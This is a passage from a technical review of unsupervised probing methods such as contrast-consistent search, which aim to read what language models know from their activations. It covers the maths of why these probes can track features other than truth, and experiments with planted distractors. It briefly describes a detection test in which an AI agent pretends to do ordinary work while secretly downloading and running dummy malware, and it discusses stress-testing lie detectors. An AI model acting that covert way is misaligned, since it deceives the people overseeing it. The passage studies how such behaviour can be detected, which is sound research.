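Without centring, this solution would be easy to find. In the earlier one-number example, the "Yes" texts had activations of 6 or 4 and the "No" texts −4 or −6. With θ = 1 and b = 0, every "Yes" text gets a probability of at least 0.98 and every "No" text at most 0.02. The average loss is below 0.0002, even though the probe has learned only which word comes last.

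Centring prevents any linear probe from answering "Yes" to every training question. The probe answers "Yes" when θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive, and centring makes these values add up to zero over the training set, so they cannot all be positive for any choice of θ and b.

Even with this guarantee, a probe can still give the answer "Yes" to 99 questions out of 100, because ninety-nine values of +1 and one of −99 also add up to zero. The guarantee also covers only the questions used to compute the means, and it doesn't extend to nonlinear probes, which could separate the two groups of texts by something other than their averages.

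The same failure occurs in methods that use no probe. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe internal coherence maximization, a search for a set of labels in which the language model can predict each label from all the others. Prediction is trivial if every example has the same label, so they subtract a penalty for logical contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one mathematics problem both true, or saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. Without the penalty, the search almost always collapsed to a single label on Alpaca, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot responses, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The comparison rule excludes both constant answers, but the mathematics rule still allows every answer to be false. In *Eliciting base models with simple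 unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later reran the method on Alpaca with the original settings. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then dropped to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A single label would score about 50% on a balanced set, so this may be a different kind of collapse. One of their simpler methods keeps the 64 most confident "true" labels and the 64 most confident "false" ones, which excludes a constant answer but works only if there are enough correct labels of both kinds.

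### When one answer is rare

Centring prevents constant answers by removing the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, on the assumption that this difference comes from the wording. If "Yes" is usually the right answer, part of the difference comes from whether the texts are true, and centring removes that part too.

Let π be the share of questions for which "Yes" is right. In the one-number example, truth contributes +1 or −1 to each activation. Among the "Yes" texts this contribution averages 2π − 1, so its variance after centring is

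1 − (2π − 1)² = 4π(1 − π)

This equals 1 on a balanced set. At π = 0.99 it is about 0.04, so truth accounts for only 4% as much variance as on a balanced set, while every unrelated feature keeps its full variance. At π = 1, truth accounts for no variance.

The differences x⁺ − x⁻ also become lopsided. They equal 4(1 − π) when "Yes" is right and −4π when "No" is right. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a probe with exactly the right direction and orientation if other features of the texts add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each difference.

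| Share of "Yes" answers | Truth variance compared with a balanced set | Difference if "Yes" is right | Difference if "No" is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2 | −2 | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 1.2 | −2.8 | 92% |
| 90% | 36% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 69% |
| 99% | 4% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 52% |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | none | 50% |

Imbalance therefore makes the truth direction harder to find, and it puts the threshold in the wrong place even if the search finds that direction. The threshold is easier to fix. At π = 0.99 the two groups are still 4 apart, and moving the threshold from 0 to −1.96 brings accuracy back to 98%.

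The experiments by Canavan and colleagues isolate the harder problem because they measured how well each probe ranks right answers above wrong ones, which does not depend on the threshold. On the school mathematics problems described earlier, CCS did worse when every training solution was correct but not when every solution was wrong. Uneven shifts could produce this pattern. Suppose truth shifts the activations by 0.5 for half of the wrong solutions and by 1.5 for the other half. Centring on a training set of only wrong solutions then leaves a fifth of the variance of a balanced set. A model may well detect some wrong solutions much more easily than others, while correct solutions look more alike. That would explain the asymmetry, though nobody has tested this explanation.

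Canavan and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, detecting which sequences of ten computer commands were malicious. In the malicious ones, an AI agent pretended to do an ordinary job while downloading dummy malware, which it ran at the tenth step. The researchers made the training set 50%, 99% or 100% safe and tested a range of methods with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

When 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe, only one method scored above 0.75 AUROC (0.5 is chance). It was a supervised probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it reached 0.87 with the 70B model. The imbalance could not affect this probe because it was not trained on the command sequences. With the 8B model it scored only 0.67, while methods such as CCS could reach 0.75 on a balanced training set.

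Imbalance explains only part of these poor results. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, an online summary of the same work, that unsupervised methods did badly even on the balanced set because of prominent features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so length did not distinguish them.

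Canavan and colleagues suggest a possible remedy that they did not test. A weak classifier, such as the model's own zero-shot answers, could roughly label the questions, and one could then sample equally from the two labels. When one answer is rare, the classifier would have to be quite accurate for this to help much. If 1% of the correct answers are "No" and the classifier is right 70% of the time for both answers, only 2.3% of the questions it labels "No" are labeled correctly. Drawing half of the sample from that group raises the overall share of "No" answers from 1% to 1.4%, and the truth variance from 4% to about 5% of its balanced value. A classifier with 95% accuracy would raise the truth variance to 30% of its balanced value, but anyone who had one would have less need for CCS.

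Comparisons offer a simpler way to avoid this problem. Asking both whether solution A is better than solution B and whether B is better than A makes "Yes" the right answer exactly half of the time, without any labels. A question about a single sequence of commands has no order to swap, so the only way to form its opposite is to add a "not", which brings in the problems with negation described earlier.

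### What labels can do about each failure

The outputs alone show when a probe gives every text the same number. Labels are useful when the outputs are close together but not identical, as they were for the BoolQ decoder. A probe that guesses at random gets at least nine out of ten labelled questions right, in one orientation or the other, only 2% of the time, while the decoder probe would do so 98% of the time. Ten labels are therefore usually enough to distinguish a good probe with closely spaced outputs from an uninformative one.

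Labels can also be used in training. The usual supervised loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the probe gives to the right answer. If a probe returns the same constant k for every input, its estimate for "Yes" is ½(k + 1 − k) = 0.5, so its loss on each label is ln 2, or about 0.69. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. The supervised loss therefore penalizes constant probes, as the confidence loss already does, but unlike the confidence loss it also moves the probe towards right answers.

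A constant answer is also visible without labels, but it might be correct, since every answer in the set could really be "Yes". One trusted "No" label is enough to show that it isn't. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99, that label adds 4.6 to the log loss, more than 450 "Yes" labels add together. Trusted "Yes" labels can never reveal that a probe always answers "Yes". If 99% of the answers are "Yes" and people label questions at random, they need about 300 labels for a 95% chance of including a "No". Deliberately looking for questions whose answer is "No", or constructing some, takes far fewer labels.

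After centring, labels of a single class are worse than uninformative. Suppose people label every training text "Yes". The supervised loss is convex in θ·x + b, so its average over many texts is never lower than its value at the average text, which centring puts at zero. No direction can therefore do better on the training set than θ = 0, and the best linear probe gives every text 0.5. Canavan and colleagues make the same point about convex losses in their summary. In their experiments, they picked the orientation of supervised probes trained on a single class after the fact, as they did for random probes.

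Reversing a probe cannot repair this either. If centring has removed the truth direction from the training data and the search has found something unrelated to truth, the probe is right about half the time whether or not it is reversed.

A few labels from both classes can help more if they are used before the search begins. Instead of subtracting the mean of all "Yes" texts, one can average the true and false "Yes" texts separately and subtract the midpoint of the two averages, then do the same for the "No" texts. In the one-number example, the midpoints are 5 and −5 for every value of π, so subtracting them removes the effect of the wording and keeps the full difference between true and false texts. The estimated midpoint is only as accurate as the average of the rarer class, which may come from a handful of texts. If all the labelled questions are easy, the method also assumes that "Yes"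 and "No" shift the activations by the same amount on hard questions as on easy ones.

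## Why any yes-no feature can satisfy the loss

Many wrong probes have zero loss, including one that answers "Yes" to everything. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the property CCS relies on, that a statement and its negation get opposite values, does not rule out any yes-no feature. Burns and colleagues had based CCS on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share.

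### A perfect probe for every feature

Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be the right answer, whether the question contains a digit, or the result of a coin flip. Now define a probe that returns p⁺ = h for the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" text. The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues is that this probe has zero loss and that its predictions are exactly h. The proof consists of substituting these values into the definitions:

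- consistency loss: (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0
- confidence loss: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
- estimated probability of "Yes": ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h

The converse also holds. If the loss on a pair is zero, the smaller probability must be 0 and the larger must be 1. A zero-loss probe therefore just picks "Yes" or "No" for each question, and any combination of picks will do. With N questions there are 2^N combinations. (A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe can only come as close to zero loss as one likes.)

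The right answers to the four questions "Are cats mammals?", "Is Paris in Italy?", "Is 22 + 59 = 81?" and "Is 7 larger than 9?" are Yes, No, Yes and No. The table lists all 16 zero-loss labellings of these questions, with the number of right answers in brackets. Each row gives a property of the questions, the labelling that answers "Yes" when the property holds, and the opposite labelling.

| Property of the question | "Yes" if it holds | "Yes" if it does not hold |
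|---|---|---|
| The right answer is "Yes" | Yes, No, Yes, No (4): the true labelling | No, Yes, No, Yes (0) |
| It is a question | Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes (2) | No, No, No, No (2) |
| It contains no digits | Yes, Yes, No, No (2) | No, No, Yes, Yes (2) |
| It contains the letter "e" | Yes, No, No, Yes (2) | No, Yes, Yes, No (2) |
| It mentions an animal | Yes, No, No, No (3) | No, Yes, Yes, Yes (1) |
| It mentions a city | No, Yes, No, No (1) | Yes, No, Yes, Yes (3) |
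| It contains a plus sign | No, No, Yes, No (3) | Yes, Yes, No, Yes (1) |
| It contains the word "than" | No, No, No, Yes (1) | Yes, Yes, Yes, No (3) |

Centring prevents a linear probe from producing the two constant labellings, which leaves 14. With 600 questions, the number of labellings has 181 digits.

The loss has so many solutions because it averages separate terms, one for each question, and no term compares one question with another. The questions are connected only by the shared θ and b, which have to produce all the probabilities.

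### The same loss for an imperfect probe

The first theorem is about perfect probes, which training never produces. The second applies to any probe p, whatever its loss. For any labelling g, it shows how to construct another probe that has the same symmetric loss as p but predicts g.

The construction uses the exclusive or, written ⊕. For two yes-no values, a ⊕ b is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to probabilities with the formula

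a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

If b is 0, the result is the original probability a, and if b is 1, the result is 1 − a.

Let f be the answer that the original probe gives to a question, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Then f ⊕ g is 1 for exactly those questions on which the probe disagrees with g. The new probe applies this switch to both halves of each pair:

p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g)

Where the probe already agrees with g, nothing changes. Where it disagrees, p⁺ becomes 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ becomes 1 − p⁻. This is the same reversal that turned a whole probe upside down, and it leaves the symmetric loss of a pair unchanged while reversing the answer. Because the loss treats each pair separately, the reversal works just as well on some of the questions as on all of them. The new answers are f ⊕ (f ⊕ g) = g, since applying the same switch twice cancels out. (The one exception is an estimate of exactly 0.5, which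 stays at 0.5 when reversed.)

If training produces a probe that is 95% accurate and has a symmetric loss of 0.03, there is a probe with exactly the same loss that is 50% accurate, and another that is 5% accurate. The loss therefore can't show whether a probe tracks truth. With the original loss, the three values are only approximately equal, but they are close whenever the probe is confident and consistent.

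### What a linear probe can express

Both theorems allow a probe to be any function from texts to probabilities, including a lookup table. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that the kind of probe used in CCS can represent these functions or that training finds them. What training finds also depends on the prompt, the optimizer and the model, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these favours truth.

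The loss does not single out the true labelling of the training questions, and requiring the CCS probe to be linear often doesn't either, because a single direction in the activations can match many of the 2^N possible labellings.

Take N questions in one phrasing. Centring makes the N "Yes" vectors add up to zero, and the N "No" vectors too. Suppose that these are the only two linear relations among the 2N vectors. A linear function can then take any values on the vectors that respect the two relations. Choose any labelling that has a "Yes" answers and N − a "No" answers, with at least one of each, and look for a θ with

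θ·x⁺ = c and θ·x⁻ = −c

where c is 1/a for each question labelled "Yes" and −1/(N − a) for each question labelled "No". The values of c add up to 1 − 1 = 0, as both relations require, so such a θ exists. With b = 0, the two probabilities of each pair add up to exactly one, and the consistency loss is zero. Making θ longer pushes one probability towards 1 and the other towards 0, so the confidence loss shrinks towards zero as well. A linear probe can therefore fit every labelling except the two constant ones.

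The condition is weaker if only the answers matter. The answers depend on the N differences x⁺ − x⁻, and centring imposes one linear relation on these differences. If they satisfy no other linear relation, then for any non-constant set of answers there is a θ that produces it. Scaling that θ to a very small norm and choosing b so that the outputs lie near 0.4 always gives a loss slightly below 0.20, the loss of the best constant probe.

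Whether this is possible depends on the width of the activations, meaning how many numbers each one contains. Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) gives widths of 1,024 for UnifiedQA and 4,096 for GPT-J. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most datasets and 300 from COPA. The table shows which labellings are achievable if centring is the only source of linear relations.

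| Training set | Most independent differences | Most independent activations | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, one phrasing | 299 | 598 | any non-constant labelling, loss near zero | any non-constant labelling, loss near zero |
| 600 questions, one phrasing | 599 | 1,198 | any non-constant labelling, loss below 0.20 | any non-constant labelling, loss near zero |
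| 600 questions, nine phrasings | 5,391 | 10,782 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The last row matters because Burns and colleagues normally trained on all of a dataset's phrasings at once, nine on average. A labelling then has to be readable from every phrasing, and most arbitrary labellings probably are not. Farquhar and colleagues used a single phrasing, after finding that using several did not systematically improve the results.

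Even when some θ can produce a labelling, training may not find it. If the activations hardly vary along the directions that the labelling needs, θ has to be very long. It has to be a hundred times as long for a direction where the activations vary by 0.01 as for one where they vary by 1. Gradient descent that starts from a short θ and runs for a fixed number of steps will usually first find a labelling that needs a shorter θ.

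Burns and colleagues trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, drawing 32 samples of each size, and found that it often did well with only a few pairs. With eight pairs and more than a thousand dimensions, a linear probe can normally fit any of the 254 non-constant labellings. If the probe still gets most test questions right, the loss cannot have singled out the truth. The search probably found it because truth was a prominent direction in the activations.

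### Fitting the training questions is not enough

A probe that fits coin flips on 600 training questions has learned nothing that applies to new questions. A feature can carry over to new questions only if the model represents it in a particular form.

Suppose each activation contains two numbers. The first, s, is +1 for a "Yes" text and −1 for a "No" text. The second, t, is +1 if the question contains a digit and −1 if not. A probe that reads t gives both halves of a pair the same probability, because both contain the same question, so its consistency loss is high. Reading s doesn't help either, because centring removes it. The probe in the first theorem returns opposite values for the "Yes" and "No" texts, and t determines which text gets which value. This is the product s·t, an exclusive or in ±1 notation. A linear probe cannot multiply its inputs, so it can read this product only if the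 model has already computed it.

Computing such a product for truth is useful to a model, since a text is true when the answer it contains matches the right answer. It is also useful for the opinion of a character in the prompt, because whether an answer matches that opinion helps predict what comes next. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe that appears to track a character's opinion may only detect whether the same word ("positive" or "negative") occurs twice, which is also a match between two features. A match between the answer and something irrelevant is less useful, but experiments with inserted random words show that probes can pick up even those matches. So any yes-no feature can satisfy the loss on a small training set, but on new questions only the features that the model combines with the answer can.

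Held-out questions can reveal that a probe has only memorized a labelling. Roger measured the loss of CCS probes on test questions, and it was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that always returns 0.4. The probes had overfitted the training questions, and on new ones they often classified both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, with high confidence.

Such a probe can still be accurate. If p⁺ is 0.99 and p⁻ is 0.9, the original loss is about 1.6, eight times the loss of the best constant output. But the estimate is ½(0.99 + 0.1) = 0.545, so the probe answers "Yes", which may well be right. Roger found that the probes were usually more confident in the correct half of the pair than in the incorrect one. Training already included a mild penalty on long θ, and removing it made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat.

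In a reply to Roger, Burns considered the distinction between training and test questions less important for an unsupervised method, because accuracy is what matters and one can always add the questions of interest to the training set without labeling them. This is a fair point about accuracy, but a low loss on training questions is no evidence that the answers are true, because a linear probe may be able to fit almost any set of answers to them.

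### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger also searched for alternative probes directly, using a method called recursive CCS that Nora Belrose had suggested. It trains an ordinary CCS probe, then a second whose direction must be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. Roger did this 20 times on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

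When the probes were trained on all of these datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Roger concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions, and that choosing between them would take more than a few bits of information. He estimated 20 bits or more, because mixtures of good directions are often good too.

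Burns answered that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many different planes can separate them, and all of these planes classify the texts in nearly the same way. In a simple example from Roger, every true text is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text is at (−1, −1, …, −1), with 20 coordinates. The 20 axes are at right angles, but they all classify the texts identically because each coordinate is a perfect classifier.

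The accuracies support Burns on this point. Two correctly oriented probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 8% + 9% = 17% of questions, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. A coin-flip feature would disagree with the truth on about half. So the first two probes on UnifiedQA are versions of the same feature, and the others are too if their accuracies stay near 91%.

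Another of Roger's experiments supports the same conclusion. When he removed the direction between the average false text and the average true text from the activations, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. In the 20-coordinate example, removing one coordinate leaves 19 perfect classifiers, but removing the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1) puts every text at zero. The many probes apparently all used information along one direction, though none pointed exactly along it. This matters much more for deleting or altering what a model represents about truth than for getting answers from it.

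On datasets where unrestricted CCS was accurate, runs from different starting points ended in roughly similar directions, so the solutions were not a random selection from these alternatives. Roger calls a cosine similarity of 0.4 already quite large in spaces with this many dimensions. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in absolute value.

Recursive CCS therefore shows that the probe is not unique, but it doesn't produce a confident, consistent probe for something other than truth. Schouten and Bloem found such a direction in Llama-2-7b, in a dataset that they had not altered for the purpose. Without the constant b, perfect consistency means θ·x⁺ = −θ·x⁻. They therefore scored each direction w of length one by the sum over all pairs of

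(w·x⁺)(w·x⁻)

Up to scale, this is the covariance from the earlier comparison of CCS with CRC-TPC. The directions that make it most negative solve an eigenvalue problem, so one calculation gives a list of orthogonal directions, ranked by eigenvalues that measure how contrastive each one is.

On Amazon reviews, one direction stood out, as expected if the pairs differ in a single feature. On COPA, which asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, two directions stood out. The first mostly separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, "His guests went hungry" lay far to one side and "His guests were gracious" far to the other. The first direction gave the right answer 53% of the time and the second 70%, slightly more than the best of 30 CCS runs (68%). So the activations contained a usable truth direction,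 but the pleasantness of the events satisfied the contrast better.

### Would more logic help?

CCS uses only one law of logic, so a natural response is to add others. Burns and colleagues list further consistency constraints among the straightforward improvements to their method. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe how to do this in general. They call a list of probabilities coherent if some single probability distribution produces all of them, and they measure incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent list. For a statement and its negation, with distance defined as twice the sum of squared differences, the result is exactly the consistency loss (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². The same definition applies to any set of logically related statements. With "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B", for example, it enforces

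P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

One of their examples has three statements about tomorrow's weather: it will be warm, it will rain, and it will be warm and rain. There are eight ways to call each of these true or false, but only four are coherent:

| Warm | Rain | Warm and rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the day is warm and dry, so the second row is true. Reversing that row gives 0, 1, 1, which would mean that the day is warm and rainy but not warm. The nearest coherent list is 0.5, 1, 0.5, and the incoherence is 2 × (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) = 1, the same as the consistency loss of a pair that gets 0 and 0. The added logic therefore rules out the reversed probe, for the same reason that conjunctions can in principle reveal a probe's orientation.

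But the three remaining rows all have zero incoherence. Hess and Levine also propose penalties for indecision, including one based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy penalty doesn't separate these rows either, because each row describes one possible day with certainty.

When m basic statements are logically independent, any of the 2^m combinations of true and false among them is possible. Each combination determines the truth value of every compound statement by the usual rules for "not", "and" and "or". The resulting values obey these rules by construction, so a loss that penalizes only violations of logic and lack of confidence is zero for all 2^m combinations, however many compound statements one adds.

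There are 2^55 ways to label ten basic statements and their 45 pairwise conjunctions true or false if each label is chosen independently. Requiring a conjunction to be labelled true exactly when both its parts are leaves 2^10 = 1,024, one for each way of labelling the ten basic statements. These include the labelling that gets all ten basic statements wrong and labels the conjunctions consistently with those errors.

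Fewer combinations are consistent if the basic statements are related. Comparing five objects by size takes ten statements of the form "x is larger than y", which have 1,024 labellings. If x is larger than y and y is larger than z, x must be larger than z, so only 120 labellings are consistent, one for each possible ordering. These include both the true order and its exact reverse.

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) contains a similar count for a learner that receives pairs of items and knows only that one item of each pair belongs to an unknown set. If a line joins the items of each pair, the learner has to determine one hidden bit for each connected group of items. In CCS each text appears in only one pair, so N questions leave N bits undetermined. If overlapping pairs connected all the texts, only the orientation bit would remain. But connecting two questions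 requires knowing whether their answers are the same or different, and logic alone does not determine this for the questions about cats and Paris.

Mathematics is an exception, because the rules of arithmetic settle whether 22 + 59 is 81. A loss that fully enforced those rules would leave only the true answer. But it would need a way to check sums, which is already a source of trusted labels.

A model represents far fewer than the 2^m logically possible features. Burns has argued that only a few features in a model will behave like truth, so a little extra information would be enough to pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model can predict internet text more easily if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Adding more tests of logical consistency would probably rule out accidental features,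 such as a random word in the prompt, but no such test would rule out a coherent set of false beliefs.

The two positions are closer than they look. Picking out one of a million features takes only 20 bits if each bit halves the number of candidates. Getting those bits is harder, since consistency cannot provide them. Farquhar and colleagues also raise the possibility of studying the model's internal mechanisms, in case it represents its own knowledge with a different structure from the beliefs of others.

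## Which feature the search finds in practice

The loss permits any feature that the model combines with the answer. In practice, which one the search returns depends mostly on salience and, to a lesser extent, on the probe's starting values and the wording of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a second feature to ordinary datasets and checking whether the probes tracked that feature or the right answers.

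Farquhar and colleagues used three language models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with CRC-TPC and with k-means, which sorts the differences x⁺ − x⁻ into two groups of nearby points, and ran each method with 50 random seeds. They reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. A supervised probe scored well throughout, but it was tested on its own training questions. A linear probe can often fit even arbitrary labels on its training questions, so the high scores are weak evidence that the activations encoded the truth.

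### Two random words

The first experiment used IMDb, a dataset of film reviews. The two texts in each contrast pair contained the same review, followed in one by the claim that its sentiment was "positive" and in the other by the claim that it was "negative". In the modified version, both texts ended with an extra word, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well with the normal prompts. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. CRC-TPC and k-means instead separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews with high accuracy, and many CCS runs did so perfectly.

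Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so the probe must respond to a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Centring doesn't remove this combination because only half of the "positive" texts have it, so it averages out to zero.

The CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values, split into two groups, one with perfect accuracy on the extra words and one with much lower accuracy. The second group had not found the truth either, since overall accuracy on sentiment was about 50%. Some runs may instead have found a feature that matches sentiment on the Banana reviews and its opposite on the Shed reviews, since a probe for that feature would score 50% on both measures.

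The result was similar on BoolQ, though the methods were not very accurate there even without the extra words. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a short text, CRC-TPC and k-means still found the right answers despite the extra words. Some CCS runs did too, but others distinguished Banana from Shed instead. T5-11B behaved like Chinchilla on the first two datasets, with lower accuracy, but on DBpedia all the unsupervised methods were at chance with this model. The instruction-tuned model was more resistant to the extra words, but its CCS runs still split into two groups.

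### How the starting point can decide

A simplified case shows why runs on the same data can find different features. Suppose each centred activation contains only two numbers. The first is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The second is +m if the text has the combination above ("positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed") and −m if not. The two activations in each pair are then negatives of each other, so with b = 0 the consistency loss is zero for every θ, and only the confidence loss depends on θ.

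Suppose θ = (u, v), where u and v are both positive. The size of θ·x is u + mv on the half of the questions where truth and the extra words indicate the same answer, and |u − mv| on the half where they indicate opposite answers. If u = mv, the two parts cancel on the second half and the probe returns 0.5 for those questions, so the average loss is at least 0.125.

This creates a ridge between two valleys. The confidence loss is steepest for questions where the two parts nearly cancel, so gradient descent enlarges the larger part and shrinks the smaller one. A run that starts with u > mv ends with a truth probe, and a run that starts with u < mv ends with a Banana-or-Shed probe. If the starting direction is random, the share of runs that find truth is

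(2/π) × arctan(1/m)

| Strength of the extra words relative to truth (m) | CCS runs that find truth | Feature that CRC-TPC finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | truth |
| 1 | 50% | undetermined |
| 2 | 30% | extra words |
| 5 | 13% | extra words |
| 10 | 6% | extra words |

The first row resembles the DBpedia result, in which CRC-TPC found the right answers every time but CCS found them only sometimes. Real activations have thousands of other directions, so the percentages are only illustrative.

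Keeping the run with the lowest loss does not help when truth is the less salient feature. After equal training, the more salient feature usually has the lower loss, because the same length of θ produces more confident probabilities. At m = 2, the best of ten runs would be a truth probe only if all ten had started on truth's side of the ridge, which happens about one time in 200,000. The rule makes the outcome less random by choosing the more salient feature more reliably, so it is very effective when that feature is truth.

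### Alice's opinion

Ending every text with "Banana" or "Shed" is not very realistic, so in their second experiment Farquhar and colleagues added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each film review. They assigned these opinions at random, and the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies.

On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS runs did not split into two groups, and the problem appeared in every layer the researchers tested. The other datasets and T5-11B mostly gave the same result. For T5-FLAN-XXL, one mention of Alice's opinion was not enough to produce this result, so the researchers had her repeat it in several different sentences. With five mentions, the probes often predicted her opinion too, though the CCS runs again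 split into two groups.

The probes may only detect the repeated word "positive" or "negative", so this result does not show that they read a representation of Alice's beliefs. A language model would also be expected to represent this match prominently, because if everyone copies Alice, her word is the best predictor of the next answer, whatever the review says.

The third experiment, on DBpedia, avoided the repeated word. Half of the texts were about companies and half about the other thirteen topics. The prompt contained three worked examples in which Alice chose between two topics. In the modified version, she answered correctly except when the text was about a company, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". She had not yet answered the final question, so there was no stated opinion to match.

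On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on the company texts but did well on the other topics. CRC-TPC and k-means remained accurate on both. But a plot of the activations showed four clusters, divided by the right answer and by Alice's answer, so the researchers think these methods could also have picked the wrong division. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with either prompt. T5-11B was not a useful test because its CCS probes seemed to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company, even with the normal prompt.

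*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports a different outcome from an attempt to repeat this experiment on smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate on the company texts, and none adopted Alice's answers. CRC-TPC got every company text right. The model's own answers did follow Alice's. Their accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt described her bias. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B's answers fell from 97% to 17%.

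The Mistral result supports the original idea behind CCS, since the probes found the right answers in a model that was giving wrong ones. The researchers think model size is the most likely reason for the difference from Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters. A larger model may represent Alice's opinion more clearly, making it salient enough for the search to find. Comparing two models of different designs cannot establish this, but such a trend would be worrying for a method intended for very capable models.

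Role-play still causes errors in more recent probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested whether eight probes from earlier work would flag the falsehoods. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came with the same description of the character. A probe that only detects the description of a conspiracy theorist can separate false statements from ordinary true ones, but not from true ones made by the same character.

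### The wording of the prompt

In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without adding a competing feature. The default prompt asked whether a given answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to take the question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt described a Professor Smith who had been given the same instructions.

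On Chinchilla, the default prompt gave poor accuracy, and the other two prompts did better, especially with CRC-TPC and k-means. The effect was less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such instructions. One could object that the instructions make the model evaluate the answers more carefully, in which case the probe should change.

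A later experiment weakens this objection. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tests the same three prompts with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements. A supervised probe reached 81% with all three. CCS averaged 66% with the default prompt, 73% with the literal one and 76% with the professor. CRC-TPC rose from 66% with the default prompt to 79% with either set of instructions. A linear probe could therefore recover the truth equally well from all three sets of activations, and the instructions mainly affected how easy it was to find without labels. On TruthfulQA, the results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

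Nobody can choose the best prompt this way without labels. The professor prompt looks better only because the researchers knew the right answers.

### Why high variance wins

Schouten and Bloem trace the preference for salient features to the confidence loss. This loss is small when θ·x is far from zero for at least one member of each pair. Lengthening θ or turning it towards a direction in which the activations vary more can achieve this. If the length of θ is fixed, only turning it is possible.

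They tested this on Llama-2-7b by comparing trained probes with the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by decreasing variance. For each probe, they calculated how much of θ lay within the first few components. On IMDb, almost none of θ did when probes were trained only on the consistency loss. Adding the confidence loss increased this share, and probes trained only on the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component alone. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016.

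The confidence loss favours high-variance directions, which often helps the search find truth. The two statements in each contrast pair are designed to differ in whether they are true, so truth is often among the directions with the most variance after centring. But when another feature varies more, the loss favours that feature, as in the experiments with Banana and Alice.

If salience mostly determines which feature the search finds, the choice of loss should matter little. Scott Emmons drew that conclusion in 2023 from the original results for CRC-TPC, and the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues largely support it. On Chinchilla, CRC-TPC and k-means often did at least as well as CCS and varied less between seeds.

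Farquhar and colleagues also compared the two methods question by question. Two methods with accuracies a and b that make independent errors agree on a share of questions equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two methods with 80% accuracy would agree 68% of the time if their errors were independent. In every case examined, CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more often than independent errors would predict. This is weak evidence that they follow the same feature, because different methods may fail on the same hard questions. The evidence is stronger when both methods are only 50% accurate and still agree more than predicted, since they must then be following the same wrong feature at least some of the time.

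### A search without a starting point

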